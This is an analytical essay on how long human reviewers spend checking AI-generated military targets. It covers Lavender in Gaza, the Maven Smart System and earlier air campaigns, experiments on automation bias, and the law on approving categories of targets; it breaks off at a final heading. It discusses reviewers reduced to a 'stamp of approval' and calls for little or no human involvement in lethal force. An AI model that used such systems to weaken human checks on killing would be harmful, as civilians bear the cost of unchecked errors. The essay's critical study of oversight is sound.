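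Several people usually look at each target, and adding up their time can be misleading too. If an analyst, an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a commander spend five minutes each, the target gets 20 minutes of staff time, but nobody has thought about it for longer than five. If all four read the same one-page summary, the extra reviewers may add very little. They add more if one checks the person's identity, another the likely blast and another the legal reasoning. Any step that only one person can perform also limits the whole process. A commander who personally approved 1,000 strikes in a day would have about 86 seconds for each, even working all 24 hours, and adding more lawyers would not increase that time.

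Targets also differ in difficulty. A legal team would average 20 minutes per target if it spent ten minutes on each of 900 isolated radar sites and nearly two hours on each of 100 buildings in crowded streets. A team that spent exactly 20 minutes on every target would have the same average but do a much worse job on the buildings.

Review time also depends on when targets arrive. Fourteen lawyers who take 20 minutes per target clear 42 an hour, which is just enough for 1,000 in a 24-hour day if the targets arrive evenly. Suppose 100 arrive in each of the first three hours. By the end of the third hour, 174 targets are waiting, and the last in line will wait about four hours. That delay matters little for a factory, but a mobile launcher will probably have moved. If the lawyers keep up with arrivals instead, the average for the day is still 20 minutes, but they have only about eight minutes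 for each of those 300 targets and 25 minutes for each of the other 700.

Reviewers also spend time on proposals they reject. If they reject half, they examine two proposals for every strike, so dividing total review time by the number of strikes overstates the time spent on each proposal.

### Twenty seconds for a Lavender target

The best-known figure for review time in a real war comes from a senior Israeli officer, identified only as B., who used Lavender in Gaza and spoke to Abraham. B. said he would spend 20 seconds on each target at the review stage and do dozens a day, and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

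B. was talking about suspected junior militants whom Lavender had marked. According to Abraham's sources, the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, which would be around 21 October 2023. The approval came after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. B. said that he and his colleagues carried out checks at first, but at some point came to rely on the system and checked only that the target was a man.

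An officer could confirm that a target was male by listening to a voice. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake. Several of the officers said the protocol required no other human check before the army bombed a junior suspect's home. This check could catch a woman the software had wrongly listed, but not a male civil defence worker or a man who had been given a militant's old phone.

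According to the same officers, approving the killing of one person in earlier wars took a long process they called "incrimination". Staff cross-checked the evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, and found out where he lived, how to reach him and when he was at home. They could do this by hand because the list contained only a few dozen senior men before the army widened it to every rank.

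B. said that once he had confirmed the target was a man, he had permission to bomb, "subject to an examination of collateral damage". His figure of 20 seconds therefore covers only the check on whether the suspect was a fighter, and not the separate estimate of how many other people would die with him.

The check seems to have been short mainly because the protocol required so little, rather than because officers had only 20 seconds to spare. By B.'s own numbers, 60 checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes. If he had done nothing else in a 12-hour shift, he could have given each suspect 12 minutes. He surely had other duties, so he had less time than that for each. Another officer, who defended the practice, told Abraham that only a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time, and that for junior militants one had to accept the software's margin of error.

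His defence has some legal basis, since what is "feasible" depends partly on military considerations and analysts have limited time. But a suspect's low rank is a better reason to delay the strike until somebody has checked the target than to skip the check, because killing him brings less military advantage and the army loses less by waiting.

The figure of 20 seconds comes from one anonymous person's recollection. The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* includes the same quotation, but this is not independent confirmation, because Abraham had shared his six sources' testimony with the newspaper before publication. Abraham attributes both the 20 seconds and a remark about the machine doing it "coldly" to B., whereas the Guardian attributes them to two different users of Lavender. Fortune noted that it could not verify the officers' accounts.

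Still, although B. is anonymous, his account of how little he did is more credible because he mostly approved of Lavender and wasn't trying to discredit it. He said the system had proven itself, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Several officers also described what the check involved, but there is less support for its exact length.

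IHL sets no minimum review time, and a commander might need only 20 seconds to confirm what analysts took a week to establish. On B.'s account, though, everything established about the individual beforehand came from software. The legal scholars Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer, in Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), find it questionable whether such a review meets the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. They stress that they are not judging any particular attack. They see scale as the main problem, because software can flag thousands of people almost simultaneously and tempts officers to accept its results without proper verification.

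### The Israeli account of the same process

The IDF describes a much longer process, in which the analyst's independent examination, the intelligence officer's approval and the commander's decision are separate steps taken by different people. Officers from other professions also assess the target before the commander decides. The IDF told the Guardian that its procedures require an assessment of the military advantage and the expected collateral damage for each target. Its later account adds that the procedures forbid strikes on whole categories of targets without assessing each strike.

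Defenders of the Israeli process also describe a "target room", where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers review suggested targets. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) relays a similar report about the Gospel, in which the system shows the analyst the information behind each recommendation, the analyst examines the intelligence independently, and at least one other party separately reviews and approves the decision. When ACRI questioned the army about the system, military lawyers replied on 29 February 2024 that its use was "fully consistent" with Israel's legal obligations. ACRI was not satisfied and wrote again in April, jointly with the Akevot Institute.

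Much of this is compatible with the testimony. The Gospel suggests buildings, while the 20 seconds applied to people. Staff in a target room could have debated a command post for an hour on the same day that B. cleared sixty names. Lawyers and engineers could also have taken part in the collateral damage step that B. mentioned. The accounts directly conflict over whether an analyst independently examined the evidence on each junior suspect. The IDF says its rules required this, and the officers say the army told them it was unnecessary. Here too the IDF's evidence is its rules, while the officers' evidence is first-hand but comes from a few people, who can't speak for every unit.

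Neither account gives the figures needed for the division. The IDF doesn't say how many analysts or lawyers reviewed targets, how long they took or how many proposals they rejected. The officers describe their own work but not the size of the staff around them. A rejection rate would be especially useful. If the target room had rejected one proposal in five, that would be good evidence that its members were really examining them. A rate near zero would need an explanation.

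The army's answer about the volume of targets, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), is that its targeting staff work "day and night". Longer hours increase the average review time per target, but by an unknown amount.

A high strike rate does not by itself prove that reviews lasted seconds, because the time per target also depends on how many staff checked targets and for how long, and those numbers are missing. Israel struck around 430 targets a day in the first five weeks, and its Targeting Directorate has hundreds of staff. If 300 of them worked 12 hours a day and spent a tenth of that time checking finished proposals, they would have had 360 hours a day, or about 50 minutes for each target struck. These staffing figures are guesses, so the result is not an estimate of what happened.

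The same staff would need about 12 weeks to examine all 37,000 names on Lavender's list at 50 minutes each, with no time left for any other target. An army in that position could still examine each suspect properly just before striking him, but it could not have examined everyone on the list in the first weeks of the war. So it matters a great deal whether Israeli analysts did their independent examination when a name went onto the list, before the strike, or not at all.

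### Twenty people, two thousand people and a thousand decisions an hour

The most quoted American figures come from exercises. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps helped to develop the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, selecting the lawful ones and assigning them to firing units. They began with simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets.

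Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writes that the corps matched the performance of the American cell for time-critical targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, and the 2003 cell had more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023. She was studying how the Army built the system, and she doesn't say how many targets either cell handled or how many mistakes they made. Her comparison is reasonable evidence that the software saves a great deal of labour, but it doesn't establish how carefully the 20 people looked at each target.

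Later publications repeat the finding without testing it independently. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates it to 2022 and says that 20 people did work that had "required" 2,000, which is slightly stronger than the original wording. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes the original passage but dates the finding to the 2023–24 exercises.

If 20 people really handled as many targets as 2,000 had, and at the same pace, the staff time per target fell by 99 per cent. Much of the lost time may have been drudgery. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, as saying that before such software people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. For a staff of 2,000, that is equivalent to 60 people doing analysis full time. Twenty people would then have a third of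 the old analysis time, even if the software did all the data gathering. Cukor was speaking loosely, and not about that particular cell, so the fraction means little. But removing drudgery doesn't obviously account for the whole reduction.

Probasco also reports that Army leaders hope the system will let firing units make "one thousand high-quality decisions" on the battlefield in one hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". Some readers combine this goal with the team of 20. Twenty people have 72,000 seconds between them in an hour, or 72 seconds per decision if only one person works on each and nobody does anything else. If four people had to look at every target, each would have 18 seconds per target.

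The original report does not combine these figures. It attributes the goal to "firing units", in the plural, and gives no headcount. With 200 people spread over many units, the same goal would allow 12 minutes per decision. Because the thousand decisions are a goal, the 72-second figure is not evidence of what the Army has achieved or even planned. The thousand decisions also include dismissals, so a unit could meet the goal while striking far fewer than a thousand targets. Many dismissals are quick, for example when the software has marked a farm tractor as a tank.

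Press coverage made the goal sound more extreme. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, describes the goal as helping "a commander" process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which would leave one person 3.6 seconds for each. The Army Times headline *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* links the figure of 1,000 to small teams and replaces decisions with targets.

Some of the other speeds officers quote have little to do with judgement. A general from the corps told C4ISRNET that a digital "target pass" now takes under a minute. Handing over a target's details faster does not reduce the time for examining it, and may even free some. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, while people will always decide what to shoot. His one-line statement, which Mikolic-Torreira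 and Probasco quote at the head of their paper, does not make clear whether he meant the search for data or the review of targets. A faster search would be a gain in efficiency, but if he meant review, the time left for it would be close to B.'s 20 seconds.

### Kosovo and Libya

In air campaigns before this software, reviews were sometimes short even when target production was slow, and sometimes long even when the campaign opened fast.

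For the Kosovo war of 1999, a group at the headquarters of US European Command reviewed all fixed targets. Montgomery, its legal member, describes the work in *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*. He attended one of the first meetings of the planning group in early July 1998, more than eight months before the bombing began. As war became more likely, staff developed sets of targets for each possible course of action, then refined and discussed them. Montgomery saw his task largely as finding the assumptions in a plan, such as those about the weather, the effect of a weapon or whether people would be present, and objecting when they went beyond what a reasonable person would assume.

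NATO hit 53 targets on the first day, mostly air defences and radar sites, according to Human Rights Watch. A single lawyer working only on these since July 1998 could have spent more than three working days on each. The real time was shorter, because the target sets were no doubt larger and Montgomery had other duties. But lawyers could still have spent an hour or more on each target, because they could do most of the work before the war.

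After the first month, NATO's pace rose to as many as 80 targets a day, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* reported during the campaign. About 50 were fixed sites, and another 20 to 30 were targets of opportunity, which crews or sensors found while aircraft were already in the area or waiting on alert. If one lawyer had reviewed 50 new fixed targets in a 12-hour day, each target would have received about 14 minutes. This is a low estimate because more than one lawyer worked on the campaign and many of the files were months old. The group's review of fixed targets did not cover the targets of opportunity.

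More review time did not prevent every serious mistake. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in the same campaign, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite as an example of errors that persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. A long review based on wrong information may be less useful than a short one based on accurate information.

Hart (2025), a retired British air vice-marshal, writes in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* that NATO struggled to strike even 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya in 2011. At that rate, ten lawyers on eight-hour shifts could have spent about three hours on each target, but the rate doesn't show how long reviews actually took. Hart blames the low number on a shortage of trained targeting staff, systems that couldn't handle data fast enough, and the legal and political friction of an alliance. He also recalls an officer's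 complaint about "Post-it note" methods. A target could spend two days in a queue between national headquarters without getting a long review.

Hart now advises Oracle, a company that sells the cloud computing he recommends, and his figure for Libya supports his case for replacing the old system. His case is serious because a war against a major power could require hundreds of strikes a day. He wants NATO to raise its capacity more than tenfold without employing more people to develop targets. With a fixed staff working the same hours, that would cut the human time per target by more than nine-tenths, for example from an hour to less than six minutes. Some of the lost minutes would have gone to searching and copying that software can do, but Hart does not claim that all of them would. He wants commanders, lawyers and politicians to become comfortable with limited, and sometimes no, direct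 human involvement in the use of lethal force.

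## What reviewers catch when they work quickly

Extra time helps only if a reviewer can use it to find mistakes. No army appears to have published how many wrong targets its reviewers caught, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments in which volunteers, cadets or medical specialists received computer advice that was sometimes wrong. There is less evidence on Maven's accuracy, and it comes from press reports and officials' statements.

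### When a second look counts as a check

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out that a false output from decision-support software causes harm only if a person accepts and acts on it. Safety therefore depends on whether the user can challenge, correct or disregard the output, or is merely a "passive approver".

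In the earlier example, an officer has given his phone to a cousin. If software proposes the cousin's house for attack, a reviewer who reads only the software's summary sees the same phone at the same address and cannot find the mistake. To find it, the reviewer needs independent information, such as a recording of the caller's voice, along with the time to listen and the skill to recognise that the voice is not the officer's. The reviewer must also be free to refuse the target without being punished for slowing the work. If any of these is missing, the error will probably go uncorrected.

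Independent information is hard to find when software gathers everything in one place. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven Smart System takes in more than 179 data feeds, and that adding language models raised its capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. She thinks the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. Just Security also questions whether people exercise meaningful control if they approve final outputs without examining the data and assumptions behind them.

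### Automation bias, anchoring and fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. It can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice, for example by approving the cousin's house (a commission error), or to miss something because the software did not mark it, such as a clinic next door (an omission error).

Anchoring is the pull of the first piece of information a person receives, often a number. Researchers measure it like this:

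weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a reviewer reads a file and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a man is a fighter. The reviewer then sees a score of 90 on the screen and settles on 70. The reviewer has moved 20 of the 40 points towards the score, so the weight of advice is one half. If the unit approves targets at 70 or above, this partial shift changes the outcome. A displayed estimate of civilian deaths could have a similar effect.

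Fatigue can cause mistakes even when a machine gives no advice. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes labelling and sorting imagery as tedious work that can lead to "fatigue-driven errors", and gives this as a reason to automate it. Approving one proposal after another is also repetitive, so it could lead to similar errors.

Shorter shifts help with fatigue, and hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement helps with anchoring. Neither does much to reduce automation bias if the reviewer has nothing to check the machine's output against.

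### West Point cadets and the general public

The experiment closest to military targeting is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, West Point, out of 529 invited by a course director. They compared the cadets with 702 people from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, they kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

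Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, judging by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they played ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features obscured. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the instructions described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

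The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). In trials where the AI's advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Because there were so few cadets, their true rate could plausibly be between about 4 and 12 per cent.

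Kahn and colleagues also measured the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, which they call algorithm aversion. It can be just as deadly, and they cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. In the experiment, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and members of the public in 45.1 per cent.

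Those last two figures are doubtful. The paper reports counting only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, making 1,180 trials, and about 44 per cent of those, or roughly 520, included AI advice. That nearly matches the 516 trials counted, so the count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who answered correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected right advice. The comparison between cadets and the public on wrong advice is safer, because the same problem affects both groups.

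It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They had more education about AI, but they also differed from the public in other ways, and the two surveys were three years apart. The researchers say they cannot prove that training made the difference. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6), which the researchers read as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. If an army exaggerated how well it had tested a system, such cadets might well trust the system too much.

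### When reviewers cannot look again

An earlier experiment found far more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues gave 135 people a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, for 0.65 seconds apiece. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random.

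When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent, little better than guessing. Those who reversed their answer were no more confident afterwards than before, so they seem to have changed it while still unsure.

The results may differ from West Point's partly because the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had to rely on their memory of a symbol. The studies differed in other ways too, including the use of a talking humanoid robot, and Holbrook's team did not intend to model real targeting. Still, a reviewer who has only a summary and a score is more like Holbrook's participants than the cadets.

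Expertise helps reviewers catch an AI's errors, but not always enough. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with paid online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label, tutors got 66 per cent of the questions wrong and the online participants 75.5 per cent. When it gave only written reasoning, the groups did not differ significantly. This matters for language models because they can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

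Training can improve some skills. Kamali, Gerstner and Hullman found that a brief course raised people's accuracy at telling real images from AI-generated ones from 72 to 81 per cent. Most of the gain came from mistaking fewer real images for AI-generated ones.

### Ten seconds and a number on the screen

The most detailed recent evidence on time pressure comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the specialists repeated the task with an AI estimate on the screen. They had ten seconds for each image in half of the trials and no limit in the rest.

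AI advice reduced the typical error in the estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But with the advice, the specialists did worse on a yes-or-no question that matters for genetic testing, whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of the sample. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, about 7 per cent, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice, while in only 29 they corrected a wrong judgement after right advice. Approving a target is also a yes-or-no decision, so better average estimates would not guarantee better approvals.

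The number of overturned judgements was 19 both with and without the time limit, but the average error in those cases was larger with the limit, at 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. Anchoring was also stronger with the limit. In the statistical model, the weight on the AI's number rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the specialist's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

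Nineteen cases are too few to rule out a modest effect on frequency. No specialist repeated the task unaided after two weeks, so some might have changed their minds without the AI. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists usually hurry because many cases are waiting, not because of a countdown, which is also true of people reviewing targets.

The timing of the advice also matters. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on decision support in emergency medicine, summarises earlier experiments in which hurried people tended to stay with whichever came first, the AI's recommendation or their own decision. Reviewers who record their judgement before seeing the score should therefore be somewhat less likely to abandon it. But another experiment in the same summary found that, under time pressure, showing AI advice first produced faster answers at similar accuracy, so an army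 that values speed has a reason to show the score first.

### Maven's early test on tanks

The tank figures mentioned earlier (60 per cent for Maven, or 30 in snow, against 84 for human analysts) come from Bloomberg and are the only widely quoted accuracy figures for the system. They had been published by 2024, but the accounts that repeat them give no date for the test. Just Security places it in Maven's early testing, while the Kyiv Independent presented the figures as the system's performance at the time and added that, according to Bloomberg, the technology was improving.

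The figures apparently measure how often the software recognised a tank, not how often it mistook a bus or tractor for one. The rate of such mistakes matters more for civilians. The secondhand accounts also don't include a human score for snow.

The test does illustrate omission errors. If 100 tanks are present and the software marks 60, an analyst who checks only the marked objects can find at most 60, while an analyst working without the software would find about 84. Missing a tank is mainly a military problem, but software that marks civilians near a target could miss them in the same way.

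Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One, reports an older, higher figure of about 80 per cent accuracy for Maven a week into its first combat trials, when the software was sorting drone video into people, vehicles and types of building. That was a different task, so the later, lower figure is not evidence that Maven got worse.

No comparable later result appears to be public. MeriTalk reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of Maven, has created formal evaluation criteria and accredited a Maven model. In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Frank Whitworth, speaking for the agency, says that Maven now has many more models, which are meant to identify targets more accurately. These statements are evidence of testing, but they give no reason to assume that the software still scores 60 per cent or that it now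 outperforms human analysts.

### What the experiments cannot show

None of these experiments involved lawyers or officers approving real strikes. The cadets were students answering a survey that took about 12 minutes, so their results can't show what happens near the end of a 12-hour shift. No commander was waiting for an answer, and nobody had to refuse a superior.

The participants also faced no legal liability. Real responsibility might make reviewers more careful, but *Raising the Stakes* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. Participants with more at stake took longer to decide, yet showed a trend towards deferring more to wrong AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when participants were paid for accuracy, though payment did make them more willing to withhold judgement. This is a particular problem in targeting,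 because a reviewer who won't admit doubt will not apply the legal presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian.

Real systems may also be wrong less often than the experimental advisers, whose advice at West Point was wrong about half the time. That could make the systems' errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

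Bias does not cause every poor review. Staff may adopt the software's list because their command told them to, as officers said happened with Lavender, and not because they overestimate the software. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and attribute the problem to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. On either account, training individual reviewers would not fix a commander's bad instruction.

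### Measuring whether review works

A low rejection rate can mean that the proposals were good or that the reviewers were poor. In this invented example, two units reject the same share of proposals:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong proposals among them | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 18 | 18 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 2 | 2 |
| Rejection rate | 2% | 2% |
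| Wrong proposals approved | 2 | 182 |

Unit A catches 90 per cent of the wrong proposals and Unit B catches 9 per cent. In a real war nobody knows how many proposals are wrong, so nobody can tell the two units apart by their rejection rates.

Planted errors could show how many faults reviewers catch. A separate team would put files with known faults into the queue, such as an outdated photograph or a phone that has changed hands, and remove the files before they reached anyone who could order a strike. If the team planted 50, Unit A would catch about 45 and Unit B four or five. The faults would have to be as hard to spot as real ones. The team should also plant sound proposals, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

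In a blind second review, another reviewer receives the underlying evidence for a random sample of real, approved targets, without the software's score or the first reviewer's decision. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the first review was missing things, though somebody would still have to find out who was right. The second reviewer should preferably be new to the software, because in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, an earlier set of experiments, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after its help ended. A blind review cannot catch a mistake in the evidence that both reviewers rely on, but planted errors can test whether reviewers look beyond the file.

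An army could also record each reviewer's judgement before and after the score appears, much as Rosbach's team did with pathologists. It could then calculate how often reviewers keep their own correct answer when the AI's answer is wrong, a measure used in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). This requires cases with known answers, which planted files would provide.

The reported sample check of Lavender estimated the software's error rate, but did not measure how many of those errors the officers caught.

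## Approving whole categories of targets in advance

An army with more proposed targets than its reviewers can assess individually can save time by settling some questions once for a whole category. For example, a legal adviser who has decided that enemy rocket launchers are military objectives need not decide this again for each launcher. But advance approval cannot settle questions whose answers differ from target to target.

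### What an army can decide once

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of targeting software into three main stages. In legal qualification, an army decides whom or what it may lawfully attack, either individually ("this bridge") or as a class ("active members of armed group X"). In classification, people or programs decide whether each candidate belongs to that class. In identification and location, the attacker finds the listed person or object and confirms it is the right one.

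Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets applies at every stage, because a mistake at any stage can kill civilians. For example, an army may carefully establish that a factory is a military objective, but if it orders its pilots to bomb from so high up that they cannot tell it from similar civilian factories, they may still hit the wrong one.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, identifies four elements of verification: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character, and individuation, which means confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one already checked. Sari writes about weapons that select targets themselves, but the Article 57 duty he analyses applies equally to an officer approving proposals on a screen. He concludes that the duty applies to the specific person or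 object, not to the category. Even if every rocket launcher is a military objective, someone must still check that the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher and not, for example, a lorry.

Case law supports him. Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, defended attacks by citing the character of the zones they hit. In 2009 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected this defense and required a case-by-case distinction between civilians and combatants. Israel's Supreme Court, in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, required “most thoroughly verified” information about a civilian's identity and activity before the army could attack that person for taking part in hostilities.

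### A rocket launcher and a member of an armed group

Wolf's stages raise these questions for two common categories:

| Stage | Rocket launcher | Member of an armed group | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Are enemy launchers military objectives? | May the army attack the group's fighters? | Once, while the facts stay the same |
| Classification | Is this vehicle a launcher? | Is this man one of the fighters? | For each vehicle or man |
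| Identification and location | Is the vehicle in the sights the one the analyst saw? | Is the man in this house the man in the file? | For each strike |

Some of Sari's elements span more than one row. Deciding the target's legal character begins in the first row, with the general rule, and ends in the second, when somebody applies that rule to a particular vehicle or person. Staff need information, and an assessment of its reliability, for both of the lower rows. Individuation belongs in the last row.

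An army can easily decide in advance that a launcher is a military objective, but the rest of the work has to wait until a a particular vehicle is found. Suppose a drone sends an image of a long vehicle under netting. An analyst looks for a second source, checks how old and how sharp the images are, and concludes that the vehicle is a launcher. When the aircraft arrives 20 minutes later, the crew must confirm that they are looking at the same vehicle and not at a lorry that has since parked nearby.

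The fighter is harder to classify because his appearance doesn't settle whether he is a lawful target. Wolf distinguishes the features that make somebody a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from proxy features, which only tend to go with them. A uniform is a very good proxy in a war between two regular armies, because soldiers wear it and civilians don't. Members of armed groups often avoid any such sign, so software has to combine many weak ones, such as contacts and changes of phone. In Wolf's invented example, a person who shows all ten signs on a list has a 90 per cent probability of being a fighter. With nine signs, the probability might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which one is missing.

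Wolf also points out that in ordinary combat, soldiers typically need either to classify a person or to identify him, but not both. A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform can classify him without knowing his name, and a team hunting a named commander only has to recognise him. An army that works from a software-generated list of names has to classify each man first and find him later, and it can make a mistake at either step.

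### Lawful uses of categories

Armies routinely approve categories of targets in advance, and the law allows it. Rules of engagement may treat an enemy force as “declared hostile”, which lets soldiers use deadly force against its members once they have positively identified them. Soldiers then don't have to decide whether members of that force are lawful targets, but they still have to establish that the person in front of them is a member.

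Membership-based targeting works similarly. An army may attack people because they belong to an armed group, whatever they are doing at the time, even if they are asleep. A civilian who joins the fighting for one afternoon is a lawful target only while taking part. It is difficult to decide who counts as a member. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC limited membership to people whose continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities, which excludes a group's cooks, fundraisers and preachers. The United States uses a broader test.

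An army can approve a category of targets before it knows where any of them are. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area to detect radar signals. Its operators load the signatures of hostile air-defence radars before launch. The weapon compares each signal with those signatures, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar goes silent. No one chooses a particular radar beforehand, but the weapon checks each one individually for the feature that defines the category. Software that infers membership of an armed group from phone habits has no such defining feature to test for.

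The Harpy's check doesn't determine whether an attack is proportionate, though. Sari argues that nobody can judge that before there is a specific target, because the expected harm depends on where the target is and what surrounds it.

### Dual-use buildings and “power targets”

Bridges, power stations, telephone exchanges and office towers can serve both civilians and soldiers. The law has no separate category for such dual-use objects, so each must pass the ordinary test for a military objective at the time of the attack. An approval for "bridges" would cover a bridge that leads only to a school as well as one that carries the enemy's fuel.

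The best-known dispute about such a category concerns Gaza. In November 2023, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli intelligence sources used the term “power targets” for high-rises, residential towers and public buildings such as banks, universities and government offices. By the army's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days of the war were in this category. According to The New Yorker's *Inside Israel’s Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024), +972 found that the army had increased the number of targets it treated as legitimate.

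The anonymous sources said these strikes were partly meant to shock Palestinian society into pressuring Hamas. One added that every tower hit contained something the army could define as a military target, usually a floor with some link to Hamas.

A floor that Hamas commanders are using may well make a building a military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether the other floors then count as civilian property in the proportionality judgement. The case for treating the building as a military objective is much weaker if Hamas merely rents the floor or left it last year. Civilian pressure on Hamas is not the "definite military advantage" that Article 52 requires, and the Protocol prohibits attacks whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. The army's figures show that the category was large, but determining how many of the 1,329 buildings qualified as military objectives would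 require the file on each one.

### Uncertain and former members

Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting, and it employed clerks, teachers and police officers, so many people there had some tie to it but no part in its armed wing. A program trained on records of known fighters may pick up signs that these people share with the fighters. Training data can mislead in other ways too. Wolf describes a program trained where the fighters came mostly from one ethnic group and the civilians from another. If an army used it where the civilians also belonged to the fighters' group, the program could treat their appearance or dress as evidence against them.

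People who leave an armed group cause a similar problem. Under the ICRC's guidance, a fighter can leave without announcing it, for example by staying away permanently and returning to civilian life. His name is still in captured membership files, and his old comrades' numbers are still in his phone. A program that relies on such signs may classify him much as it did before he left. A reviewer would need recent evidence of what he is doing, which the general rule that fighters are lawful targets doesn't provide.

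If doubt remains about whether someone is a civilian, the Protocol presumes that he is. This presumption applies to each person individually, so an army cannot rebut it for one man by showing that most people on the list he is on are fighters, unless that share is itself strong enough evidence about him. The central question about Lavender is whether the share of fighters on a list can be strong enough evidence about one person on it.

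### Civilians near a lawful target

Even when an army has the right man, the commander cannot tell from the approval of his category who else is in the building. The officers who spoke to +972 described a second program, “Where's Daddy?”, which tracked men on the target list and alerted staff when they reached home. Wolf observes that choosing to attack men at home would appear to maximise the harm to others, which falls under the separate duty to minimise that harm.

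Israel reportedly also estimated civilian numbers in bulk. According to Just Security, the army had long divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks, and relied heavily on a rudimentary statistical model to assess how many civilians were in a building. In a hypothetical case, such a model might estimate that a quarter of a sector's residents have stayed. It would then estimate ten people in any house that held 40 before the war, even if one such house is now empty and another holds 60 people who fled from elsewhere. The sector's average could be correct while both estimates are badly wrong.

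### What Lavender's sample check measured

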